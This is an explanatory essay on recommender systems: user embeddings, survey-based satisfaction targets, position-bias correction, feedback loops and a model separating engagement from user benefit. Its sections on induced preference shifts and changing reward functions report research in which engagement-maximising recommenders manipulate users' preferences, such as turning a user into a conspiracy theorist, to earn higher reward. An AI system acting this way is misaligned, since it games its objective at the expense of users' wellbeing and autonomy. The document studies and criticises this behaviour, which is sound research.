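| Score of the tutorial | 1.5 | 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 |

Every prediction is unchanged, but the tutorial's second number is now 0 and the clip's is −2. The user's 0.5 looks like a dislike of provocation. In general, for any invertible matrix A, the developer can replace h by Ah and every v by (Aᵀ)⁻¹v without changing any prediction, because the two changes cancel in the product. No amount of data on users' choices can distinguish the two versions. Reward functions have a similar ambiguity, as the previous section showed.

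The change also affects which users look alike. A second user with the vector (0.5, 1) has a cosine similarity to the first of 0.80 in the original coordinates and 0.96 in the new ones, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Advertisers and platforms use such similarities to find people who resemble a group of known customers. In *Fusion Strategies for Learning User Embeddings with Neural Networks*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2019) trained networks on film ratings and combined the user and item information in several ways. The method of combining them affected both the accuracy of the predictions and how well the distances between vectors matched the similarity between users. They suggest that developers who want the embeddings themselves should reconsider choosing models by predictive accuracy.

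### From early recommenders to behavioural foundation models

Learned user vectors predate transformer recommenders. *PALATE* (2026) mentions a YouTube model that learned them by predicting what people would watch, and an Airbnb model that learned vectors for listings and types of user. Kang and McAuley applied the transformer's attention mechanism to interaction histories in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (2018), and their model, SASRec, is still a standard baseline. BERT4Rec (2019) hides items in the middle of a history and predicts them from the events on both sides.

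Later models generate recommendations much as a language model generates text. TIGER (2023) gives each item a short code based on its content and generates the code of the next item. HSTU (2024) uses a generative sequence model both to find candidates and to rank them. Companies also train one large model on general behaviour, which they call a foundation model because they reuse its user vectors in many products. *PALATE* keeps such a model frozen and passes its user vectors to a separate ranking system. Other developers feed user vectors to language models so that the answers can reflect a person's past behaviour.

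Netflix's version has a billion parameters, not counting the layers that store and score titles, and trains on 2 trillion tokens of behaviour in each cycle. Xu and colleagues ran it for a week on the traffic of a million users, without showing them its recommendations, and compared it with a model of 2 million parameters. They measured mean reciprocal rank, the average of scores that are 1 when the correct title is ranked first, ½ when it is second, ⅓ when it is third and so on. The large model scored 22.5 per cent higher on long-term taste, 11.3 per cent higher on short-term engagement and 7.4 per cent higher on viewing that depends mostly on timing and availability. For titles too new to be in its vocabulary, the gain was 28.1 per cent. The large model also had a different training target and a better way of representing new titles, so size alone doesn't explain these gains.

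In a separate comparison, the researchers varied only the model's size. The fitted curve for long-term taste levelled off at a mean reciprocal rank of 0.31, roughly the score of a model that always ranks the right title third. The curve for short-term engagement levelled off at 0.60. These limits apply to one dataset and one training target, but they suggest that a larger model would not remove most of the uncertainty about what people will want to watch over the longer term.

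The Netflix results also suggest that a user vector mixes lasting tastes with temporary moods. When the researchers used predictions 48 hours old, accuracy on short-term engagement fell by 41 per cent, while accuracy on long-term taste changed by at most 4 per cent. A developer who treats the whole vector as a stable ranking of titles would mistake temporary moods for lasting preferences.

Longer histories help too, but with diminishing returns. In *PRISM* (2026), a ranking model's prediction error fell by 0.06 per cent when the developers kept 26 events of each user's history and by 0.17 per cent when they kept 240. Each doubling of the history made the reduction about 1.38 times as large.

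Developers who only want to predict behaviour still have to choose a measure of success. In *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences*, Brüel Gabrielsson (2026) trained about 600 models on retail searches, views, clicks and purchases. He found that the loss computed on a sample of items did not always reliably indicate how well a model ranked the full catalogue, and that the best training recipe depended on which measure of ranking he used.

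### What a user vector holds

The network computes the vector h from the log, so h can't contain anything about a user that the log doesn't. Two people with identical histories get identical vectors, even if one enjoyed the time she spent and the other regretted it. But people with similar histories may feel similarly on average, and a developer who has asked some users how they felt can test whether the vectors predict their answers.

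A common test is the linear probe. The developer freezes the network, collects labels for some users and trains only a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the numbers in h. Such a classifier doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because its weights can change to compensate. *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity* (2026) uses linear probes to evaluate user vectors on data covering user preference, risk control, recommendation and marketing. It reports averages over these uses, so a good score could come mostly from spotting risky borrowers rather than from identifying what users like.

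Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, looked for meaning in user vectors without choosing the labels in advance. They start from the idea that each person's behaviour is a mixture of a few modes, such as "dog lover" and "new parent". If a shop represents a customer by the average of the vectors of her purchases, and 70 per cent of those come from the first mode and 30 per cent from the second, then her vector is approximately

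h ≈ 0.7 × (average vector of a dog lover's purchases) + 0.3 × (average vector of a new parent's purchases)

The modes are therefore directions in the space of vectors, and a direction usually involves many coordinates. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find these directions. This is a small network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each user's vector from only a few of them.

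They first tested this on 100,000 simulated shoppers whose purchases a language model had written to fit 75 known modes. The autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 from the user vectors of a transformer trained on these purchases. They then applied the method to 5,027 real American shoppers, using simpler vectors based on the categories of their purchases. A language model named each direction after reading the histories of users who scored high on it, and the researchers searched these names for people who had recently had a child or moved house. The users at the top of the lists were on average 5.3 times as likely as a typical shopper to have reported the event in a survey, compared with 2.1 times for a search based on summaries of the purchase categories.

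In the film-ratings data, some directions tracked how heavily people used the service rather than which films they liked, and the researchers relabelled them before searching. The vectors also held some information about users' demographics. Kozaczuk and colleagues warn that naming the directions makes sensitive traits easier to infer, though it also lets a company find and remove the directions that reveal them. Their labels cover purchases, life events, viewing and demographics, so someone can score high on "new parent" or "heavy user" without being satisfied with what the system recommends.

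### Predicting survey answers

TikTok has tested whether its embeddings help to predict satisfaction. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes surveys in the feed that ask users whether they liked a recent video. A network predicts the answer from TikTok's existing embeddings of the user, the video and its author, along with attributes such as language, region and device. Its AUC for the answer "I don't like it" was 0.74. This means that, given one video that a user said she disliked and one that got a different answer, the network gives the disliked video the higher predicted chance of dislike 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

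The result shows that the embeddings and attributes together help predict survey answers, but the network may have learned more about users than about videos. If some people say "I don't like it" far more often than others, a network could beat 50 per cent just by identifying those people, without predicting which videos suit anyone. Comparing answers from the same person would settle this, but too few users had answered several surveys for Yu and colleagues to do so. They instead checked how well the scores separated the videos each user had liked, shared or saved from the rest. They got 0.70, but this measures agreement with behaviour, which the survey was meant to go beyond.

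People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. The researchers trained a second network to predict each person's probability of answering, and weighted each answer by 1 divided by that probability. An answer from someone with a 2 per cent chance of responding then counts five times as much as one from someone with a 10 per cent chance. This raised the AUC to 0.77. The correction works only if people who answer resemble non-respondents with similar input data.

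TikTok multiplies each of these predictions by a weight and adds the results to the video's other scores, such as the score for likes. In the two-item example, suppose a survey model gives the clip a 40 per cent chance of a satisfied answer and the tutorial 80 per cent. With a weight of w, the totals are 2 + 0.4w and 1.5 + 0.8w, so the tutorial comes first only if w is above 1.25. Neither the log nor the survey determines w, so the developer has to decide how much a satisfied answer should count relative to a likely click. After TikTok launched its survey model, reports fell by 1.75 per cent, dislikes by 2.57 per cent and survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06 per cent.

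Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, added a similar target at Kuaishou. The app shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5 per cent of views, and users answer it less than 2 per cent of the time, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. In ordinary training, the behavioural data would outweigh these answers. The researchers therefore trained a separate part of the network on the answers and added a loss that moves the main ranking towards the order that part predicts.

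They tested the system for a week in two parts of the app.

| Change against the existing system | First part of the app | Second part of the app |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Time in the app | +0.40% | +0.34% |

Li and colleagues take the longer viewing times as a sign of lasting value to users, but a week is too short to show that. The question also appears only after a user has watched at least seven seconds or half of the video, so it misses videos that people leave at once. And because it covers only one video at a time, the woman in her third hour could truthfully answer "satisfied" after every football quarrel and still wish the next morning that she had gone to bed.

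Meta's survey question for Facebook Reels comes closer to measuring a stable taste. It asks users to rate how well a video matches their interests on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains that the survey model takes the system's existing predictions of user behaviour as additional inputs, so it learns which patterns of predicted behaviour go with a good match. Lakhani (2026), in *Meta’s New Reels Algorithm Prioritises “True Interest” Over Engagement*, reports that precision rose from 48.3 to 63.2 per cent. This means users confirmed a larger share of the matches that the system predicted, but precision does not account for good matches that the system missed.

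Some developers choose a survey question because its answers predict whether users come back. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) links users' opinions of individual posts to retention, and reports that ranking posts with a model that predicts those opinions increased engagement and return visits while reducing exposure to low-quality content. This is useful to a platform, but users can return out of habit as well as because they benefit.

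None of these questions covers regret, which people may feel about a whole session rather than any one video. For *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), participants rated their agreement with "I feel regret about this phone use session" from 1 to 7. The ratings differed significantly between activities, for example between reading comments and communicating with others. One participant said she regretted "the random stuff" a little more than content she had looked for. This suggests that logging how a user reached a video could help predict regret. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) tries to predict regretted sessions from the user's context and wearable sensors, which can capture information missing from an app's own log. To test whether a user vector predicts regret, a developer would need users' regret ratings for sessions as labels.

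### The inversion problem

Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "inversion problem" for the gap between what these systems predict and what their developers hope to learn. In an inversion problem, the goal depends on a mental state that the data don't measure, so the analyst has to infer that state from behaviour. They compare this to sonar, where a submarine's crew can convert the return times of sound waves into distances only if they know how fast sound travels in water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity, and timing more echoes would not replace that knowledge.

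Kleinberg and colleagues give software that reads X-rays as one example. Developers usually train it to predict what a radiologist would write, although they want to know what the radiologist would conclude when working at their best. Radiologists may make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, and a network trained on their reports learns to reproduce those errors. Training it on more X-rays would make it reproduce them more accurately. A record of how long each radiologist had been working would help to separate fatigue from expertise, but Kleinberg and colleagues say that developers typically don't collect it.

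Their evidence on feeds comes from an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. In the United States, News Feed ranked posts lower when the user's friend was of another race, even after the researchers accounted for the user's interest in the content. In India, it did the same to posts by Muslim friends of Hindu users. Yet when the researchers asked users which posts they wanted to see, users valued posts from both groups of friends about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more slowly, didn't show this pattern. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure also seemed to increase the bias. These results fit the view that the feed learned from quick, automatic reactions, although the two Facebook tools differ in more than how quickly people use them.

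Kleinberg and colleagues recommend using small surveys to learn how behaviour relates to mental states in different groups, and applying the result to everyone. A survey might show, for instance, that 50-year-olds regret most of the crisps they eat while teenage athletes don't. The survey targets at TikTok, Kuaishou and Meta work roughly like this. But answering a survey is also behaviour, and people may answer carelessly or say what sounds good. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore also want explicit psychological models. Even a person's most careful recorded action may be partly automatic, so estimating what they would do with full deliberation requires extrapolating beyond the data.

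A defender of pure prediction can reply that many products don't need any of this. A shop deciding how much dog food to stock only needs to know what customers will buy, and a bank looking for stolen cards only needs to know which payments are unusual. Where benefit does matter, predicted choices are often a good guide to it, as when someone looks for a recipe he has cooked before. Prediction also requires fewer assumptions, and its mistakes can be found by checking it against the next events, whereas a wrong assumption about automatic steps can't be detected from the log. A company that wants to know whether a new ranking is good for users can show it to a random group and look at renewals or survey answers, without a theory of how users think.

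This reply is convincing when behaviour is the goal, or when what people do rarely differs from what they would endorse. It fails when a system uses predictions to decide what to show and people often do things they would not endorse. Imagine two users with the same history and so the same vector, (1, 0.5). Both open the provocative clip 62 per cent of the time. One is happy with that, while the other would like to watch mostly tutorials but finds the clips hard to resist. For both users, a better predictor gets closer to 62 per cent and ranks the clip first. Asking them would reveal the difference, and the developer could use their answers.

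Prediction still relies on psychological assumptions when developers use it to rank items, as the example of X's fifteen predicted actions showed. The Netflix model's training loss gives each future title a weight, which can reflect watch time, completion, freshness or diversity. A developer who sets that weight by watch time has assumed that longer viewing is better for the user. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that combining several measures doesn't remove the problem if none of them measures what the developer cares about.

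## How the system shapes the behaviour it records

Suppose an app's recommender shows clip A 900 times and clip B 50 times, and users click on A 90 times and on B 10 times. A developer who counts clicks would conclude that users prefer A, but A has more clicks only because the recommender showed it eighteen times as often. Dividing clicks by exposures would lead to the opposite conclusion, because users clicked on B 20 per cent of the times it was shown and on A only 10 per cent.

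The click rate is the better measure, but it can also mislead. With only fifty exposures, B's long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere between 11 and 33 per cent. The rate also counts all exposures equally, although a clip is less likely to be clicked at the bottom of a page than at the top.

### Position bias and inverse-propensity weighting

*Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) defines position bias as users being more likely to click on higher-ranked results even when those aren't the most relevant. To correct for it, an analyst needs the propensity p of each position, the probability that a user looks at an item there. Inverse-propensity weighting then weights each click by 1/p.

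Suppose B always appeared in the top position, where every user looks, and A always appeared in the fifth, where 40 per cent of users look.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures | 900 | 50 |
| Clicks | 90 | 10 |
| Clicks per exposure | 10% | 20% |
| Propensity p | 0.4 | 1 |
| Weighted clicks (clicks ÷ p) | 225 | 10 |
| Weighted clicks per exposure | 25% | 20% |

Only about 360 users looked at A, and 90 of them clicked, which puts it ahead again, at 25 per cent to B's 20. But that gap could easily be chance, so the developer should show B more often before choosing between them.

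Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, used this weighting to score a new ranking of search results before any user had seen it. A good ranking puts relevant results near the top, so they add up the positions of the relevant results, and a lower total is better. The log reveals only the relevant results that users clicked on, so they estimate the total for a new ranking S from n logged searches:

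estimated score of S = (1/n) × Σ (position of the result in S) / p, where the sum runs over every click and p is the propensity of the position where the user clicked

If a relevant result is in a position that users look at with probability p = 0.4, it gets a click in about 40 of 100 searches. Each click counts 1/p = 2.5 times, so the total is about 100. On average, every relevant result counts once per search, wherever it appeared. A result without a click adds nothing to the sum, which is right because the user may never have looked at it. Even with some careless clicks, the estimate puts competing rankings in the right order on average, as long as users who look at a result click more often when it is relevant.

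To estimate the propensities, Joachims and colleagues ran a small experiment on a search engine for scientific articles. For a week, the engine swapped the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. Comparing the click rates of the same results in different positions gives the ratios between the propensities, which are all the method needs. The lowest propensity was about 0.12 of the top position's, so a click in that position counted roughly eight times as much as one at the top. A ranking system trained with these weights significantly outperformed the engine's hand-crafted one in a live test.

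The researchers also simulated clicks on results that people had already rated for relevance. With more data, the weighted system approached the quality of one trained on the complete ratings, while a system that ignored position bias hardly improved. With little data, the weighted system did worse, because a few heavily weighted clicks can dominate the estimate. Setting a minimum propensity limits those weights. This helped with small samples, but it brings back some of the bias.

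### When weighting fails

Weighting can't help with clip C, which the app never showed. Its propensity is zero and it has no clicks to weight. The estimate is proven to be correct on average only if every relevant item has a propensity above zero. The random recommendations in the KuaiRand logs meet this requirement for the clips in their pool, but most logs contain nothing similar.

Weighting also fails if the analyst doesn't know the propensities and can't estimate them. If A is always fifth, its click rate of 10 per cent could mean that 40 per cent of users looked and a quarter of those clicked, or that everyone looked and a tenth clicked. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) studies this problem in two-tower models, which companies use to correct for click biases. In these models, one neural network estimates an item's relevance from its content, and another estimates from its position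 and similar features whether the user looked. If the production system never moves items between positions, the log may not contain enough information to separate an item's relevance from the effect of its position.

Even a swap experiment gives only an average propensity for each position. Joachims and colleagues' method requires propensities to depend only on things the analyst can observe. If tired users scroll less and also like different clips, and the log doesn't record tiredness, the weights will be wrong. In Joachims and colleagues' simulations, overestimating small propensities did little damage, but underestimating them could be harmful. For example, if 10 per cent of users look at a position and the analyst assumes 1 per cent, each click there counts 100 times instead of 10.

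Results outside the laboratory have been mixed. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a large set of search logs from the Chinese company Baidu. In the original experiments on those logs, none of the four correction methods did better than a method that ignored position bias. Even when the weighting works, it only estimates what users would click on if they looked at everything, so an item with a misleading thumbnail would still get clicks.

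### Separating recommendation from appeal at Netflix

A recommendation can make users aware of a title and also suggest to them that they will like it. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, tried to separate this influence from the appeal of the title itself. They fitted a logit model to the daily choices of about 2 million American Netflix users over 35 days in early 2025. In the model, a user's utility from a title is

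(user's current tastes) · (title's characteristics) + recommendation bonus + random part

The first term multiplies two learned vectors, as in the embedding models, and the user's vector depends on what she has already watched. The bonus depends on the title and on how prominently Netflix recommended it. The user can also choose to watch nothing on Netflix that day.

The bonus is hard to estimate because Netflix recommends titles to people who are likely to watch them anyway. The researchers therefore compare users who look alike in the data but received different recommendations. They attribute the differences in recommendations to random exploration, in which the recommender varies what it shows to learn. The comparison is fair only if the model includes everything that influenced both the recommendation and the viewing. If the recommender used information about someone's tastes that the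 model lacks, the estimated bonus would include some of the title's own appeal.

A separate randomised experiment tested the model. For five weeks, Netflix showed eight groups of about a million users more titles of a particular kind, such as films or series, in place of some other titles. The researchers measured where the viewing of the displaced titles went. For example, if those titles lost 100 viewings, a documentary gained 20 and 50 users watched nothing instead, then 20 per cent of the lost viewing went to the documentary and 50 per cent left Netflix. The researchers then fitted the model to users outside the eight groups and used it to predict these percentages. The correlation between predictions and results was 0.86, which is good evidence that the model predicts how viewers substitute one title for another, although it doesn't test every assumption behind the bonus.

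The model predicts that engagement would fall by 4 per cent if Netflix went back to matrix factorisation, an older method that learns one vector per user and one per title. It would fall by 12 per cent if everyone saw the same popular titles, and by 16 per cent if recommendations were random. Engagement here is the probability that a user watches something on a given day. The true losses may be larger, because the model doesn't allow for users losing trust in a worse recommender.

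The researchers also asked why people watch recommended titles so much more often. Suppose an average user has a 1 per cent chance of watching a certain film without a recommendation and a 2 per cent chance with one. For users to whom Netflix would recommend the film, the chances are 5 and 10 per cent. The gap between 10 and 1 per cent has three parts.

| Part of the gap | In the example | Average share at Netflix |
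|---|---|---|
| Selection: the chosen users already liked the film more | 5 − 1 = 4 points | 51.3% |
| Exposure: a recommendation raises anyone's chance | 2 − 1 = 1 point | 6.8% |
| Targeting: it raises the chosen users' chance by more | (10 − 5) − (2 − 1) = 4 points | 41.9% |

By this estimate, a developer who attributed the whole gap to users' existing tastes would overstate the difference in taste by a factor of nearly two. The split between exposure and targeting is less certain because it depends on the form of the model. The model gives a title the same bonus for every user, so it can't represent some people trusting recommendations more than others. Because it is a logit model, that bonus still adds more percentage points for someone who already has a 5 per cent chance than for someone with a 1 per cent chance.

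None of these figures measures how much users benefit. A user who watches nothing because the recommender is worse may miss a film she would have loved, or she may get more sleep. The researchers avoid precise claims about consumer welfare because the implications would depend on what caused the extra viewing.

### Training on behaviour that the system influenced

The recommender's influence can also build up over time. Suppose the app with clips A and B gives every place on the page to the clip with the most clicks so far. Next week A takes all 950 places and gets about 95 more clicks, while B gets none. A's lead in recorded clicks grows, although B would have got about 190 clicks from the same places at its old rate.

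Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this kind of feedback loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. Each simulated community had 100 users with fixed tastes, and ten new items were added at each step. Every user chose one item per step, based on its apparent appeal and its rank in the recommendations. An item ranked tenth needed about 6.3 times the apparent appeal of the top-ranked item to be chosen over it.

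The researchers compared six recommenders. One had access to every user's true utilities, one recommended items at random, and the other four used popularity, item attributes, friends' choices or matrix factorisation. To measure how alike two users' behaviour was, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. If two users each choose ten items and five are the same, the result is 5/15, or a third. Some similarity is desirable because people share tastes, so they used the recommender with access to true utilities as their standard.

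Recommenders trained only once made users' behaviour slightly more alike than their tastes justified, but this effect later disappeared. When retrained at every step, all the recommenders except the random one made users' behaviour too alike, and the effect grew over time without a matching gain in utility. Users who got less utility tended to be those whose behaviour had become more like their nearest neighbour's.

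The feedback loop also affects tests of new recommenders. Developers often hide part of a log and check which system predicts the hidden part best. Chaney and colleagues point out that this favours systems similar to the one that produced the log. They recommend recording which recommender was running alongside what users did. In a first trial, weighting the data raised utility and made users' behaviour less alike.

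Their simulation shows that the loop can do harm, but not how much it does on a real service. The simulated users can't leave, for instance, and an item's utility doesn't depend on what else a user has watched. The Netflix model provides some evidence about real viewers. Its concentration index is the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing. Two titles with half the viewing each score 0.5, while a split of 90 to 10 scores 0.82. Replacing Netflix's current recommender with matrix factorisation would raise the index by 37.5 per cent, and showing everyone the popular titles would raise it by 42.5 per cent. Random recommendations would lower it by only 2.5 per cent.

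In Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026), Aridor suggests that recommenders from ten years ago may have had a clustering problem and that today's system does much better. That would fit Chaney and colleagues' results for the simpler methods. But the Netflix study doesn't refute the claim that the loop makes people's behaviour more similar, because it didn't simulate repeated retraining under each alternative and it measured how viewing spreads across titles rather than how alike users are.

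### When the feed changes the user

In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, users' preferences stay fixed while their behaviour changes. Suppose instead that the woman with the video app used to find football quarrels mildly amusing and, after months of watching her feed, loves them. Her clicks now reflect her tastes accurately, but the app helped to form those tastes.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting how a new recommender would change users' preferences before it is released. They train a neural network on past recommendations and choices to estimate a user's preferences at each step, and use a logit model to link those preferences to the user's next choice. To test the new recommender, the developer simulates a user's choice from its recommendations, adds that choice to the history,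 estimates the preferences again, and repeats the process.

The developer also needs to decide which changes are worrying. Carroll and colleagues compare the predicted preferences with ones they consider relatively safe. These can be the user's initial preferences, or the preferences the user would develop if recommendations were random, which they call natural preference shifts. If the woman now values a quarrel at 8 but would have valued it at 2 under the safe preferences, the difference of 6 is a warning.

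They tested the idea on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. A myopic recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. They also trained a version that gave equal weight to the user's current, initial and natural preferences. The table shows how valuable the recommended items were under each set of preferences.

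| Preferences used to value the items | Myopic | Long-term | Long-term, with all three preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best by the standard measure because it moved users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Judged by users' initial preferences, the items it recommended had slightly negative value. The version that used all three sets of preferences largely avoided this. Its engagement was about 30 per cent lower (5.28 against 7.49), a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but that a company might not accept.

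In practice a developer would have to rely on the network's estimates, because nobody can observe the true preferences. When the researchers trained and evaluated the recommenders with these estimates, the safer version still ranked first. But the ordinary long-term recommender's estimated total across the three measures was 7.17, compared with a true total of 3.36, so a developer would have identified it as the worse system but underestimated how bad it was.

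The researchers designed the simulation so that a recommender would gain by changing users' preferences, and they acknowledge that not every real service is like this. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how often recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. The natural baseline is also open to question, because months of random videos would change people too, even though a random feed may be neutral in the sense that nobody chose its contents to please the user.

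### Which self should count

If a feed changes what a person likes, a developer who wants to satisfy that person's preferences has to decide which version of them to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this choice with a Markov decision process in which the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state. The system's actions can change that state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions.

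In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first showing and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later showing +100. If the system adds up each score as Bob gives it, the total for showing him conspiracy theories is positive from the third step on. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks work roughly like this, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

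Planning less far ahead would remove the incentive to convert Bob, but a system that plans only one step ahead chooses clickbait, which gets a good reaction now and makes users trust the recommendations less later. Planning further ahead avoids this, which is partly why YouTube explored longer planning horizons. But Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple case with one irreversible change of preferences, that a system with a long enough horizon will cause the change whenever the new preferences allow a higher average reward. No single horizon therefore prevents every kind of unwanted influence.

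They compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count.

| Whose judgement counts | Argument for it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | That is who has the experience | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | The system may change people in any way that they later approve of |
| The person at the start | The system should gain nothing by changing people | It holds people to old views and may make them unhappy later |
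| The person as they would have become without the system | People change anyway | It gives up on helping people to change for the better, and harmful influence remains possible |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves their natural development unchanged | This rules out influence | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, with no thought for later steps | The system can't plan to change anyone | It still chooses clickbait and is less capable |
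| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Some judgements are better than others | Someone has to choose, and influence remains possible |
| Every version the person could become, each at least as well off as without the system | No version has grounds for complaint | Often the only permissible action is to do nothing |

A system that serves only a person's initial preferences can still change them, as Carroll and colleagues illustrate with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that follows his initial wishes encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have wanted it.

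The mathematics also can't show which changes are bad. Bob's numbers would fit a pupil who hates her first maths lesson, comes to love the subject and is glad her teacher persisted. Most people would object to Bob's change and welcome the pupil's, because they judge how a change came about and what it led to, and the reward numbers include neither. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a richer model could let people express preferences about the changes themselves. The woman with the video app could then say that she is happy to acquire a taste for opera, but not for quarrels.

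The examples are very simple, and they show that each answer can fail, but not how often. They also assume that the analyst knows every version of the person and how the system's actions lead from one to another, whereas a developer with only an interaction log knows much less. The comparison also depends on what would happen if the system did nothing, which is hard to define for a feed that people already use every day.

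Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people usually help others in acceptable ways without a theory of which of a person's selves should count. But they add that commercial pressures on AI developers will often conflict with users' well-being, which is less often a problem when a friend is helping.

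## Models that separate engagement from benefit to the user

A developer who has decided which version of a user to serve still can't observe how much that user benefits, because the log contains only engagement. The developer therefore needs a model of how the two are related. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg and colleagues build such a model from the example of the party guest and his potato chips. They measure benefit by the judgement of the user's deliberate part. They also assume that the platform wants its users to be happy, which lets them isolate the harm caused by misreading behaviour.

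### A session with two decision-makers

The user receives items one at a time. If an item appeals to her impulsive "system 1", she goes on to the next without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, her deliberate "system 2" decides whether she stays. System 2 also decides whether to open the app.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Average value of an item to system 2 while she still wants more | 1.5 |
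| W | What she could have gained elsewhere in the time an item takes | 1 |
| q | Probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more ("span") | 0.9 |
| p | Probability that an item appeals to system 1 ("moreishness") | 0.5 |

At the start of a session, she wants to watch the first item. She wants a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the expected number of wanted items is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q), which is 10 in the example. Each is worth v − W = 0.5 more to her than what she would otherwise be doing, so her expected total gain from them is 5.

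After that she has had enough, and further items give her nothing. But she can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. She watches one unwanted item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which makes p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average. Here that is one item, and it costs her W = 1. Adding the two stretches gives

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p), or zero if this is negative

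expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p), as long as she uses the app at all

The benefit can't fall below zero because system 2 would foresee the loss and not open the app. The table shows what happens when the developer changes the content.

| Content | p | q | v | Items per session | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 11 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 14 | 1 |
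| At the limit | 5/6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 15 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 21 | 9 |
| Interesting for longer, but less valuable | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 21 | 3 |
| More valuable | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 11 | 9 |

Session length can therefore rise whether the user gains a lot or loses a lot. It mixes deliberate and automatic behaviour, like the 73 per cent of steps on which users continued in an earlier example, and the developer can't see which parameter has changed. In the last row, raising v from 1.5 to 2 more than doubles the benefit but leaves session length unchanged, so a developer who looks only at session length would see no improvement.

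As the developer raises p by making the content more moreish, sessions lengthen until p reaches 5/6. Beyond that point, the user stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only p changes, the value that maximizes session length leaves the user with zero benefit. They connect this with people who use a platform heavily and then suddenly delete their accounts.

### When longer sessions are a good sign

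Making content more moreish can benefit the user. Suppose that whatever appeals to system 1 is also more enjoyable for system 2, so that each rise of 0.1 in p adds 0.1 to v. Starting from p = 0 and v = 1.5, with q = 0.9, the benefit rises from 5 to about 9.7 when p reaches 0.68, then falls to zero at p ≈ 0.93. Session length rises over the whole range, from 10 items to about 24. A developer who raises p to lengthen sessions therefore increases the benefit to users until p reaches about 0.68, and reduces it after that.

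Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content with the longest sessions can be worse for the user than the best available content only if it is more moreish, or if it holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. In the table, the "less valuable" content nearly doubles session length while lowering the benefit from 4 to 3. It would mislead a developer even if the user had no impulsive part.

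They also show that engagement is a safe target when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item. If p never exceeds 0.1, v stays within 0.05 of 1.5, and the best content for the user has sessions of 10 items, then choosing the content with the longest sessions reduces her benefit by at most about 1.2 units. A library of lectures might meet these conditions, but a developer can't confirm that from session lengths alone.

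### Evidence about which parameter moved

The number of visitors is one clue to whether users benefit. Suppose that users differ in W because some have better things to do. With the original content, anyone whose W is below about 1.36 gains from using the app. When p rises to 0.8, this limit drops to about 1.07. Users between the two limits leave, while those who remain stay for 14 items instead of 11. A developer who measures only the sessions that take place sees an improvement, and would have to count visitors as well to notice that some had left.

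Kleinberg and colleagues also propose surveying users to check whether their longer sessions were better. This can show whether p is larger than q, because the longest sessions then consist mostly of unwanted items. It doesn't show whether a change to the app helped. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, sessions of 9 items have an average benefit of about −0.35 and sessions of 40 items about 8.5. A survey would show that the longest sessions were the best, even though raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 had reduced the user's benefit by three quarters. To detect this loss, the developer would have to survey users of both versions.

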